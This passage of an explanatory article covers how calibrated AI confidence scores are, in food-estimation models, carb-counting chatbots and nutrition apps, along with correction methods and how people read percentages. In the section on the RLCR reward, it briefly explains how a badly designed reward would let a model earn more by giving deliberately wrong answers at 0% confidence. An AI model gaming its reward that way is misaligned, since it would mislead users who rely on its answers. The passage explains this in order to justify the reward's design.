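Lian could check this explanation because the coins in the whole-food photos show how wide a scene each photo covers. For the same piece of food, his model gave lower estimates when the scene was wider, but Qwen did not. His model's estimates from overhead photos of these foods were about right on average, but Lian attributes that to how the photos happened to be framed. When he rescaled those photos to cover the same width as the cafeteria photos, the model predicted only 0.47 times the true weight.

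Density was the larger problem in the studio photos, which were taken from above like the cafeteria ones. The estimates averaged 0.96 times the labelled weight, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The table applies the typical error for each food to a 100 g portion.

| Food | Estimate for 100 g | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit yogurt | 21 g | 16–28 g |
| White rice | 36 g | 27–49 g |
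| Pita bread | 267 g | 198–360 g |
| Saltine crackers | 380 g | 281–513 g |
| Apple Cinnamon Cheerios | 687 g | 509–927 g |

None of these ranges contains 100 g. The model tended to overestimate the weight of light, bulky foods and underestimate that of dense ones, as if its estimates depended on how much food was visible but not on how dense it was. It underestimated 30% of the 162 foods by at least a third and overestimated 25% by at least half. So for more than half of the foods, the typical estimate was too far off for the range to contain the true weight.

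The model could still rank different portions of the same food from small to large. But a count of the pixels that weren't white plate ranked them just as well, so the ranking is weak evidence that the model could estimate portion size.

Giving the model more information about the food didn't solve the density problem. Lian trained a later version on studio photos as well. He then gave it the food's name as Qwen had written it, standard portion weights from a US government database and Qwen's gram estimate. None of these three inputs reduced the average error by more than 0.2 g. But one labelled photo of the same food cut the error on that food's other photos from 42.6 g to 28.3 g. The photos shared a plate, camera angle and lighting, so the gain would probably be smaller in a home kitchen.

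An app could at least warn users when a photo is unlike those its maker tested. Lian measured how closely each photo resembled the nearest cafeteria photo used in training. One cutoff flagged only 1.4% of new cafeteria photos, but 95.5% of the studio portions, 74.2% of the whole foods and 97.0% of the trays. Among the studio photos, however, the resemblance was almost unrelated to the size of the error. An app could therefore use this kind of check to warn that its usual range doesn't apply, but not to calculate a new percentage.

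### The 27,000-query carbohydrate test

For people who use insulin, the carbohydrate figure matters more than the weight. In 2026, Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* reported a test of four models, all since superseded, on 13 photos of real meals. Each model received each photo more than 500 times, 26,904 queries in total, at the lowest randomness setting available. The test used a prompt adapted from iAPS, an open-source system that automates insulin delivery.

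The prompt asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for every food item in the photo.

| Model | Mean confidence | Correlation with accuracy | Median variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | −0.17 | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.91 | −0.11 | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | −0.14 | 11.0% |

The last column is the standard deviation of a model's estimates for one photo, divided by their mean, for the median photo.

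The correlations are all weak. Even at the strongest, −0.17, confidence accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.17² ≈ 0.03). The minus signs are ambiguous. Higher confidence went with slightly worse estimates if the calculation used accuracy, as Diabettech's label suggests, but with slightly better ones if it used the size of the error.

A weak correlation between confidence scores and accuracy shows that the scores were little help in spotting errors, but it doesn't show whether they were calibrated. An app that shows the same percentage for every meal can be perfectly calibrated, and scores that correlate strongly with accuracy can still be 30 points too high.

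Testing calibration also requires knowing what the confidence score refers to, and Diabettech doesn't specify this. A score of 0.80 for "bread" could refer to the name, the portion or the carbohydrate. The distinction matters for the cheese sandwich in the test, whose bread contained 40 g of carbohydrate according to its packaging. Claude estimated about 28 g in all 510 of its queries, with a confidence of about 0.80.

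If the confidence score of 0.80 referred to being within 10 g, Claude was wrong all 510 times and overconfident by 80 points. If the score referred to being within 15 g, Claude was right every time and underconfident by 20 points. Claude would also have been underconfident if the score referred only to the sandwich's name and it had named the sandwich correctly each time.

Both Gemini models also estimated about 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g. Agreement among three models therefore did not mean the estimate was right. Someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate would take 1.2 units too little based on an estimate of 28 g.

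Claude also reported high confidence, 0.92 on average, for a photo of crema catalana, which it called "crème brûlée" in every query. That name is strictly wrong, but the two custards are very similar, so the mistake may have had little effect on the carbohydrate figure. Claude's confidence averaged a lower 0.65 for churros, the food it misidentified most. Diabettech found naming errors in 8 of the 13 photos.

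#### Was Claude's high confidence misleading?

Diabettech calls Claude's confidence scores "actively misleading" because its estimates were off by 17.3 g on average when its confidence was above 0.85, but by only 9.1 g when it was lower. The test included about 6,700 queries to Claude, but they covered only 13 meals. Claude gave nearly the same estimate each time it saw a photo, so repeating the query added little information about how its confidence varies from dish to dish.

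With so few meals, one dish can change the result substantially. If the high-confidence group contained three dishes, with errors of 5, 7 and 40 g, the average error would be 17.3 g. Without the third dish, it would be 6 g.

Meal size could also explain the difference. An error of 20% is 30 g for a paella with 150 g of carbohydrate, but only 6 g for a cookie with 30 g. If Claude gave higher confidence figures for some of the larger meals, its high-confidence estimates would have larger errors in grams even if their percentage errors were no worse. The true values are uncertain too, since only 5 of the 13 photos had the strongest kind of reference, such as packet labels and weighed portions.

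The correlation of −0.01 is also evidence against Claude's estimates getting steadily worse as its confidence rose, since that should produce a correlation clearly different from zero. The difference between the two groups may depend on Diabettech's choice of 0.85 as the cutoff. The results support the conclusion that Claude's confidence was not useful on these 13 photos, but they don't show that a higher score indicates a worse estimate.

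A convincing test would need many more meals, weighed ingredients, a stated tolerance, and statistical uncertainty calculated from the number of meals rather than the number of queries. Diabettech's follow-up, *Almost AGI?*, argues in its title that the latest models still haven't been shown to beat humans at carb counting.

### Does asking again help?

Diabettech recommends asking a model three to five times and looking at the spread of its answers, which it considers the only reliable sign of uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for one photo of paella ranged from 55 g to 484 g of carbohydrate, a difference of 42.9 units of insulin at one unit per 10 g. A user who asked only once would see one number from that range, with no indication that the next answer could be very different.

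A small spread is much less informative. Claude's estimates for the cheese sandwich varied by only 0.3%, or less than a tenth of a gram. If an app turned that spread into a 95% range, the range would be less than half a gram wide and centred on 28 g, but the true value was 40 g.

Asking the model only a few times can also miss rare, extreme answers. If it gives a wildly wrong estimate 5% of the time, the chance that five tries include no such estimate is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

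Sending the same photo repeatedly also doesn't show how much the estimates vary with the way the user took it. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, measured both sources of variation with 20 pairs of photos. Each pair showed one meal, either from two camera angles or with the dishes arranged in two ways. They sent each photo 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and asked for the meal's energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt.

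For photos A and B of one meal, they split the average squared difference between two estimates into two parts:

average squared difference = (mean_A − mean_B)² + (variance_A + variance_B)

Estimates from two photos can differ because the photos differ and because the model's answers vary randomly. Suppose a model's carbohydrate estimates average 60 g for photo A and 72 g for photo B, with a standard deviation of 5 g for each. The mean squared difference between an estimate from A and one from B is 12² + 5² + 5² = 194, of which 144 comes from the change of photo and 50 from randomness. Two such estimates therefore typically differ by about √194, or 14 g. Someone who kept resubmitting photo A would see only the random variation and miss the 12 g difference between the photos' averages.

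Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's estimates varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. The two models varied by similar amounts when given the same photo repeatedly, but GPT-5.1's estimates changed more between photos of the same meal. Energy estimates varied least relative to their size. Estimates of salt and fibre, which leave few visible clues, varied much more when the researchers resubmitted the same photo.

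They suggest combining estimates from several photos to reduce the first kind of variation, and from several requests to reduce the second. But they didn't compare any estimate with the true nutrient content, so the experiment can't show whether estimates with a smaller spread are more accurate. Averaging would not have corrected Claude's estimate of the sandwich, because every answer was about 12 g too low.

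### What commercial apps get wrong

The most recent test of commercial apps measured accuracy, not confidence. Charles and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health gave MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet photos of 102 meals from a controlled feeding study, in which kitchen staff had weighed the ingredients to 0.1 g. They presented the results in July 2026 in a conference abstract, *Photograph-based AI features in calorie-tracking apps underestimate energy content of meals*.

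According to epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026), the meals averaged 918 kcal, and all four apps underestimated, with average errors from about 250 to nearly 345 kcal. The apps missed about 30 g of fat per meal. At about 9 kcal per gram, that accounts for roughly 270 kcal, which is most or all of the shortfall. Two apps had no significant average error for carbohydrate.

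Hidden ingredients could explain these results, because cooking oil and butter are harder to see than rice or bread. Results for more than 200 other meals were similar, with the apps doing worst on meals high in fat and low in carbohydrate. For the same photo, an app could therefore be right about the food's name, close on carbohydrate and far off on calories, and one percentage can't describe the accuracy of all three.

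An earlier evaluation also found that apps were better at naming foods than estimating quantities. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address accuracy, cultural diversity* (2024) reports that MyFitnessPal and Fastic recognised a sample of 22 food images, but that the evaluation found large calorie errors for dishes such as pho and milk tea.

Average errors can't replace a calibration test. If an app is 250 kcal too low on average, it might be about 250 kcal too low on every meal, or almost exact on half of them and 500 kcal too low on the rest. The appropriate confidence in any one estimate would be very different in these two cases.

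### What the displayed figure means

Some apps show a "confidence" that has nothing to do with the photo. In Cronometer, a nutrition tracker, "data confidence" is the share of logged foods that have data for a given nutrient. If a user logs two granola bars and the database has magnesium data for only one, the confidence for magnesium is 50%. If it had data for both, the confidence would be 100%, even if the user had entered the wrong portions.

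ZOE's *Score confidence explained* describes badges that show whether the company's nutritionists have verified a food's database entry. A verified entry for pad thai can be accurate even when the user's plate holds a different dish or twice as much pad thai.

Other apps do show a confidence figure with the AI's analysis. FoodFinder, a feature that a developer proposed for the insulin-dosing app Loop, displays a percentage between 20% and 97% and flags low values. It also shows a carbohydrate range, such as 42 to 58 g. The proposal, *FoodFinder AI-powered & barcode food identification for carb entry* (taylorpatterson-T1D, 2026), doesn't explain how the app calculates the percentage or how often the true value should fall inside the range.

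FoodFinder also lets users choose which company's model analyses their photos. If the percentage depends on the model's own confidence score, switching models could change it without improving the estimate. In Diabettech's test, the average score was 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for both Gemini models.

FoodFinder's users see the percentage and must confirm the carbohydrate figure before the app uses it for dosing. In other apps, confidence can also affect what the software does. According to *ako to funguje?*, the guide to a small carb-counting app called CarbCam, the app skips one correction step for high-confidence scans. This saves work if those scans really are more accurate, but if the confidence mostly reflects how recognizable the food is, the app may skip the correction for a familiar dish whose portion it has badly misjudged.

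None of these four apps' descriptions gives how often the app's estimates are close at each confidence level, and neither the NIH test nor the Sydney evaluation measured this. A maker may have tested calibration without publishing the results, but these sources contain no evidence that an app's 80% means an 80% chance that its carbohydrate or calorie figure is close.

The data needed to check the confidence figure need not be hard to collect. FoodFinder's developer added fields that store the AI's original carbohydrate estimate and its confidence percentage to track accuracy. Comparing the stored estimates with users' corrections would be a start, although users also misjudge portions and may leave a wrong estimate unchanged. A proper test would use weighed meals, photographed on ordinary phones in ordinary kitchens, and count how many estimates marked 80% were within, say, 10 g of the true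 carbohydrate content.

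## Can miscalibrated confidence be corrected?

Developers can often bring confidence much closer to accuracy if they have enough labelled examples of the kind the system will meet in use. Some methods adjust the numbers after training without changing the model, while others train the model to give better numbers. All of these methods work less well on unfamiliar cases.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for a classifier is temperature scaling. The developer divides every raw score by the same positive number, the temperature, before softmax converts the scores to percentages. A temperature above 1 brings the percentages closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart.

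The food app gave the noodle photo raw scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, which convert to 80% confidence in pad thai. But the app was right on only 65% of the photos it labelled at 80%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.6 lowers the confidence to about 65%.

| Label | Original confidence | Raw score ÷ 1.6 | e to that power | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad thai | 80% | 1.88 | 6.5 | 65% |
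| Lo mein | 13% | 0.75 | 2.1 | 21% |
| Pad see ew | 7% | 0.31 | 1.4 | 14% |

Dividing the scores by the same positive number can't change their order, so pad thai still has the highest score. The same is true for every photo and every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data (labelled photos that the network hasn't trained on). Suppose 100 held-out photos all had the three raw scores above, and 65 showed pad thai, 21 lo mein and 14 pad see ew. The average log loss would be 0.95 without correction, 0.88 at T = 1.6 and 0.89 at T = 2. Real photos vary in their scores, so the chosen temperature is a compromise.

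### Replacing stated confidence with the observed hit rate

In histogram binning, the developer sorts held-out answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with that bin's hit rate. The food app would then show 85% instead of 95%, and 65% instead of 80%. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) analyses a common version that gives every bin the same number of answers.

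Isotonic regression learns the bin edges from the data too. It assumes that a higher stated confidence never means a lower hit rate, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes as generally safe. Suppose the app was right on 12 of 20 photos at 70% confidence but only 11 of 20 at 75%. The method treats this reversal as noise, merges the two groups and gives both a corrected confidence of 57.5% (23 of 40).

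These maps need more data than temperature scaling because they estimate many rates, each from only the answers in its own bin. Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, use a standard bound in which the possible error shrinks with the square root of the bin's size. With 100 answers in a bin, the measured hit rate is within 13.6 points of the true one at least 95% of the time. With 1,000 answers it is within 4.3 points, so ten such bins require 10,000 labelled answers. The bound is cautious. If the true rate is 80%, the error with 1,000 answers would usually be under 2.5 points.

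A temperature is a single number fitted to all the held-out answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) combines the two approaches by fitting a smooth correction first and then averaging its output within bins. For B bins and a target error of ε, the number of answers this method needs grows as B + 1/ε², whereas the square-root rule implies B/ε² for plain binning. With 10 bins and a target error of 2 percentage points, that is about 2,500 answers compared with 25,000, before constant factors that differ between the methods.

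Guo and colleagues compared the corrections on image classifiers. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Photos | Held-out photos per label | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 25 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Bird species | 14 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

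Histogram binning was slightly better than temperature scaling with 500 photos per label and clearly worse with 50 or fewer. Guo and colleagues had fitted a separate correction for each label, which left little data for each. Correcting labels separately can also change which label has the highest confidence, and it tended to lower accuracy. A much more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 25.5 points because it overfitted the held-out photos.

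Oberman and colleagues avoided this by binning only the confidence of the chosen label, whatever that label was. Their method gave an ImageNet classifier an expected calibration error of 0.7 points without changing its labels. But it gives no corrected percentages for the second or third most likely label.

### Why one temperature may not be enough

A single temperature can't correct overconfidence and underconfidence at the same time. The app that shows 80% for both ramen and pho is underconfident on ramen and overconfident on pho, so a higher temperature would improve its calibration on pho but worsen it on ramen, and a lower one would do the reverse.

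*Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) reports this problem in a classifier of virus proteins, where one shared temperature improved calibration for some categories and harmed it for others. Errors also vary among examples with the same label. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) notes that a temperature fitted to a network that is overconfident on average lowers confidence on every photo, including those where it was already right or too low. More held-out data wouldn't necessarily help. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that some models remain miscalibrated even with the best possible temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the data.

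One remedy is to give each label its own temperature, as in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020). But this requires enough held-out photos for each label, and the benefit varies. When Guo and colleagues gave each label its own multiplier, the multipliers came out nearly identical and ECE hardly changed. Labels in their datasets apparently needed similar corrections, unlike those in the protein data.

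A temperature also depends on where the held-out photos came from. Suppose an app shows 80% confidence on photos from both restaurants and home kitchens, but is right on 75% of the restaurant photos and 50% of the home ones. A temperature fitted on the restaurant photos would lower the confidence to about 75%, which is still 25 points too high for the home photos. CLIP had this problem after prompt tuning, when a multiplier that suited the new labels made calibration worse on the original ones. *Domain-adaptive and Subgroup-specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-distribution Calibration* (2024) tries to adapt to new data by using its characteristics to predict a temperature for each label and confidence level.

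The held-out labels may be debatable. If 60 of 100 people call a dish a stew and 40 call it a curry, a majority vote treats "stew" as the right answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with those fitted to the full spread of people's answers. The temperatures fitted to the full spread had a better Brier score in all nine tests when judged against that spread. The average difference was only 0.003 for photos of common objects, but 0.079 for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Isotonic regression had the same weakness when fitted to majority labels.

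Disagreement may not explain all of the language result. Dogah fitted the first kind of temperature on ordinary held-out sentences and the second kind on half of the ambiguous test sentences. In five of the six language tests, the second kind also had a lower ECE against the majority labels. Disagreement alone should have raised this ECE, so part of the difference probably comes from fitting on sentences more like the test ones.

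### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a list of labels, or a range, that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, without changing the percentages. Suppose a developer wants a rate of 90% and has 99 held-out photos. For each photo, the developer notes the percentage the app gave the correct label, even if another label scored higher. If the tenth-lowest of these percentages is 12%, then for each future photo the app will list every label that scores at least 12%. For the noodle photo, it would list pad thai (80%) and lo mein (13%) but not pad see ew (7%).

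The guarantee comes from ranking the new photo with the 99 others by the percentage the classifier gave each photo's correct label. If the new photo is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The list misses the correct label only when the new photo is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, although a bad classifier will produce long lists.

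The method works for quantities too. The developer ranks 99 held-out errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 60 g, every estimate gets a range of plus or minus 60 g.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. Random draws from the same stream of users' photos meet this condition. If the held-out photos come from a cafeteria and the new ones from home kitchens, the condition fails and coverage can be far below 90%, as it was when Lian applied ranges based on one cafeteria's dishes to other collections.

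Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over photos and over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out photos, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points, and with 1,000 by about 1 point. Coverage can also be lower than average on some foods, such as stews. A developer can run the procedure separately on stews, but only with enough labelled photos of them.

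### Asking a language model several times

Binning also works on verbalized confidence, since it needs only the stated numbers and a record of which answers were right. But if a model writes 90% after nearly every answer, the developer needs another signal to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Agreement among repeated answers can help identify which answers are likely to be wrong, because a model that is guessing often answers differently each time. It can't reveal mistakes that the model repeats every time, like Claude's estimates for the cheese sandwich. If a model names ten dishes the same way every time and gets two wrong, its agreement is 100% for all ten. Binning could lower that figure to 80%, but the answers wouldn't show which two are wrong.

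Averaging the confidence that a model states on several attempts does little to improve calibration. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ConfTuner*, using three attempts on small Llama, Qwen and Ministral models. Average expected calibration error (ECE) over five sets of questions fell by only 0.1 to 2.3 points, from starting values of 28 to 44.

A model's stated confidence can still be inconsistent across repeated answers to the same question. If it answers "pad thai, 80%" on one attempt and "lo mein, 70%" on another, the two add up to 150%, although at most one can be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found totals above 100% on unfamiliar questions, even in a model they had trained to be calibrated. When they combined repeated answers by vote, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority.

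### Rewarding honest confidence

The model that Damani and colleagues trained used a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Reasoning models often get 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sure answer and the stated confidence has no effect. RLCR subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score:

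reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest 60% earns the most. For any chance p of being right, the average reward is

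p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. A model that reports q = p therefore receives an average reward of p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer at 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Replacing the Brier term with log loss would also favor deliberate errors, because an honest 60% answer would score an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberate error at 0% would score 0.

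Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
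|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward scored as if it had stated about 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of that overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR halved the gap between stated confidence and accuracy compared with the ordinary reward, but the remaining 21 points are enough to make a stated confidence of 80% unreliable.

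Most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, and without that analysis its ECE on HotpotQA was 9 points. The model trained with the ordinary reward improved only from 37 points to 34 when asked for the same analysis. A separate model trained to judge the answers did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 7 points, but this required running two large models.

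ConfTuner applies a similar penalty more directly. It calculates the Brier penalty for every number from 0 to 100 and averages the penalties, weighting each by the model's probability of writing that number. If the model is 60% likely to write "90" and 40% likely to write "50", the average penalty for a wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Training then shifts probability towards numbers with smaller penalties.

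Li and colleagues tuned their models with only 2,000 training questions, in about four minutes on four graphics processors. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 28 points to 11 for Llama and from 44 to 19 for Ministral, but only from 38 to 29 for Qwen. The tuned Llama model also rated GPT-4o's answers, with an ECE of 9.7 points, compared with 16.4 for GPT-4o's own ratings. This could help app makers who can't retrain the model they pay for.

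### Separating what a model sees from how it reasons

A vision-language model can misread an image, or read it correctly and then reason badly. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, April 2026) proposed training models to state separate confidences for reading the image and for reasoning. The method combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. For example, visual confidence of 20% and reasoning confidence of 90% give 33%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%.

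RLCR's penalty can train the combined number, but the training data doesn't show whether the model read each image correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from two signals. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the model's description change, since the model may have invented a description that hardly depends on the image. They also measure how decisively the model chose each token.

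Across 13 sets of visual questions, ECE fell from 42.1 points to 9.8 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, and from 40.1 to 7.1 for the 8-billion version. Accuracy also rose, from 52% to 73% for the smaller model, which by itself reduces overconfidence. RLCR is a fairer comparison because it reached 70% accuracy on the same model, with an ECE of 16.7 points. Splitting the confidence in two without the visual signals barely improved on that, with an ECE of 16.4.

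Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of mathematics problems. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%, while the original model's fell only from 93% to 70%.

In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, objected that a model can lower its ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without checking the answer in front of it. They tested whether VL-Calibration's confidence depends on what the model has written:

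- **Rewording.** They replaced the model's description of the image with another one. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original 4-billion model, and in 82% to 90% after calibration training.
- **Hiding the reasoning.** When the model could no longer refer to its description and reasoning, the original model's confidence fell by 4.3 points on average. The calibrated model's rose by 1.2 points, a change that could be due to chance.
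- **Inserting an error.** They compared correct text with text containing one mistake in the description, reasoning or answer. The mistake lowered confidence by 5.9 points on average before calibration training and 5.3 points after it.

The rewording test is weak evidence because the replacement descriptions were supposed to be consistent with the image, and two accurate descriptions should produce similar confidence. Hiding the reasoning is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is calibrated both with and without its reasoning has the same average confidence in both cases, equal to its accuracy, even if its confidence in individual answers changes a lot.

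The inserted errors are a bigger problem for VL-Calibration, because its visual confidence should fall when the description contains a false detail. The errors changed only about 1.5% of the words in a typical description or chain of reasoning, and a separate model identified the flawed version only 72% to 76% of the time. Even so, a drop of about 5 points is small, and calibration training didn't increase it.

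Yang and colleagues altered the written description of the image but never the image, so their tests can't show that confidence doesn't depend on the image. Confidence fell to 22% when Xiao and colleagues removed the images, which is evidence that it does. But a missing image is easy to notice, so that result doesn't show whether confidence would also fall when the model misreads a number in a clear photo.

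VL-Calibration also made the 4-billion-parameter model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones within sets of questions, raising the average AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. The model therefore did not simply learn an average hit rate for each set. The improvement may come mainly from lower confidence on hard questions, in which case the confidence score would give little warning of a mistake on an easy one.

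Confidence that depends on recognizing familiar kinds of question may also transfer poorly to unfamiliar ones. Most of the 13 sets were mathematical. On two broader tests of visual questions, Yang and colleagues found that calibration training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE from 31.7 to 35.2 points on one and from 20.0 to 22.3 on the other. The 8-billion-parameter model's ECE fell on both, but only to 34.4 and 24.6 points.

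## What do people take the percentage to mean?

People interpret an AI's confidence percentage in different ways. Some take 80% as the chance that the answer is right. Others take it as the share of the answer that is right, or as a sign that the AI has already checked its work, so they can be misled even when the number is perfectly calibrated.

### Four readings of one number

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in *When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026. All eight used AI tools daily or weekly. Each spent an hour looking at and discussing mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. In the version with percentages, the chatbot showed 85% on one reply and 30% on the next.

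The interviewees gave the percentage at least four meanings. Suppose a chatbot gives ten instructions for looking after a plant and shows 80%.

| Reading | What 80% would imply |
|---|---|
| Chance of being right | About 80 of 100 such answers are right, and this one may contain no mistakes |
| Share of the answer that is accurate | Eight of the ten instructions are right and two are wrong |
| Fidelity to a source | Eight of the ten instructions come from the source, which may itself be wrong |
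| Proof of checking | The AI has verified the answer, so the user needn't |

Someone who reads 80% as the share of an answer that is correct believes the answer definitely contains mistakes, while someone who reads it as the chance that the answer is correct believes it might contain none. Reading it as a share can also make a serious error look minor. A reply about a drug could get 95% of its sentences right and still give the wrong dose.

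The last reading is probably the riskiest. A 23-year-old interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". But at a calibrated 85%, 15 of every 100 such answers are wrong, so anything important is still worth checking. Other interviewees used the stated confidence to decide how much research to do themselves.

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview, so someone who explains the number correctly once may still misread it later.

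Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Some called percentages vague because nothing showed how the chatbot had calculated them or what they meant. One 17-year-old preferred percentages for questions about his health but said he would want the number to be 100%, which a calibrated chatbot could show only on answers that are never wrong.

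Eight interviews can show that an interpretation exists but not how common it is. The interviewees were all under 30, and many of the quoted remarks, including the one about fidelity to a source, came from the same 17-year-old. The researchers also ran a large survey and an experiment, but they did not ask participants in either one what a percentage meant.

### The same confusion about rain

Weather forecasts have included percentages for decades, and researchers have asked far more people what those mean. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They asked which of three statements best explained a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and which explained it worst:

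- It will rain in 30% of the region.
- It will rain for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain, they mean that at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when the weather is like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose this explanation, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time", and people in all four of their cities rated the meteorologists' meaning as the worst option.

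People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the region, or for 30% of the day, mistake a probability for a proportion. If it were going to rain for 30% of the day, rain would be certain. People make the same mistake when they read an AI's 80% as the share of its answer that is correct.

Some people gave their own explanations of a 30% chance of rain. Several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, much as some chatbot users take confidence to mean agreement among sources. A woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Some people in Amsterdam thought the percentage described how much rain would fall.

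Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They had supplied a reference class, the set of cases a percentage counts, from their own point of view.

Long experience with rain forecasts seems to help only a little, even though people find out the next day whether it rained. News media had given rain probabilities in New York since 1965, in Amsterdam since 1975 and in Berlin since the late 1980s. In Milan they appeared only online, and Greek mass media didn't report them at all. Apart from New York, where people did well, cities with longer exposure did no better. Among individuals, the correlation between choosing the meteorologists' meaning and the share of their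 life spent with these forecasts was 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Users of food apps and chatbots may not learn much from experience either, especially if they never find out whether an answer was right.

#### How widespread is the misunderstanding?

The survey may exaggerate how often people misunderstand the percentage. None of its three options was "there is a 3 in 10 chance that it will rain tomorrow", which is roughly what many people wrote when they could use their own words. Someone who understood the forecast that way could still find "30% of the days like tomorrow" an odd description of a single day. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

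An earlier study, published in 1980, offered different options and got very different results. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues questioned 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students. Only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading, while 39% thought the forecast gave the chance of rain at any one place, such as their house, and 56% thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Murphy and colleagues counted only the 39% as correct.

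The time and area readings do appear in other American research. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes work by the psychologist Susan Joslyn that found both. In *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, Begley describes the same research on 450 college students and writes that only about half of people understand the forecast.

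Murphy's group attributed misreadings of rain forecasts to an unclear event (where it would rain), while Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed them to an unclear reference class (which days the percentage referred to). A food app's percentage usually specifies neither the event nor the reference class.

#### Would an explanation help?

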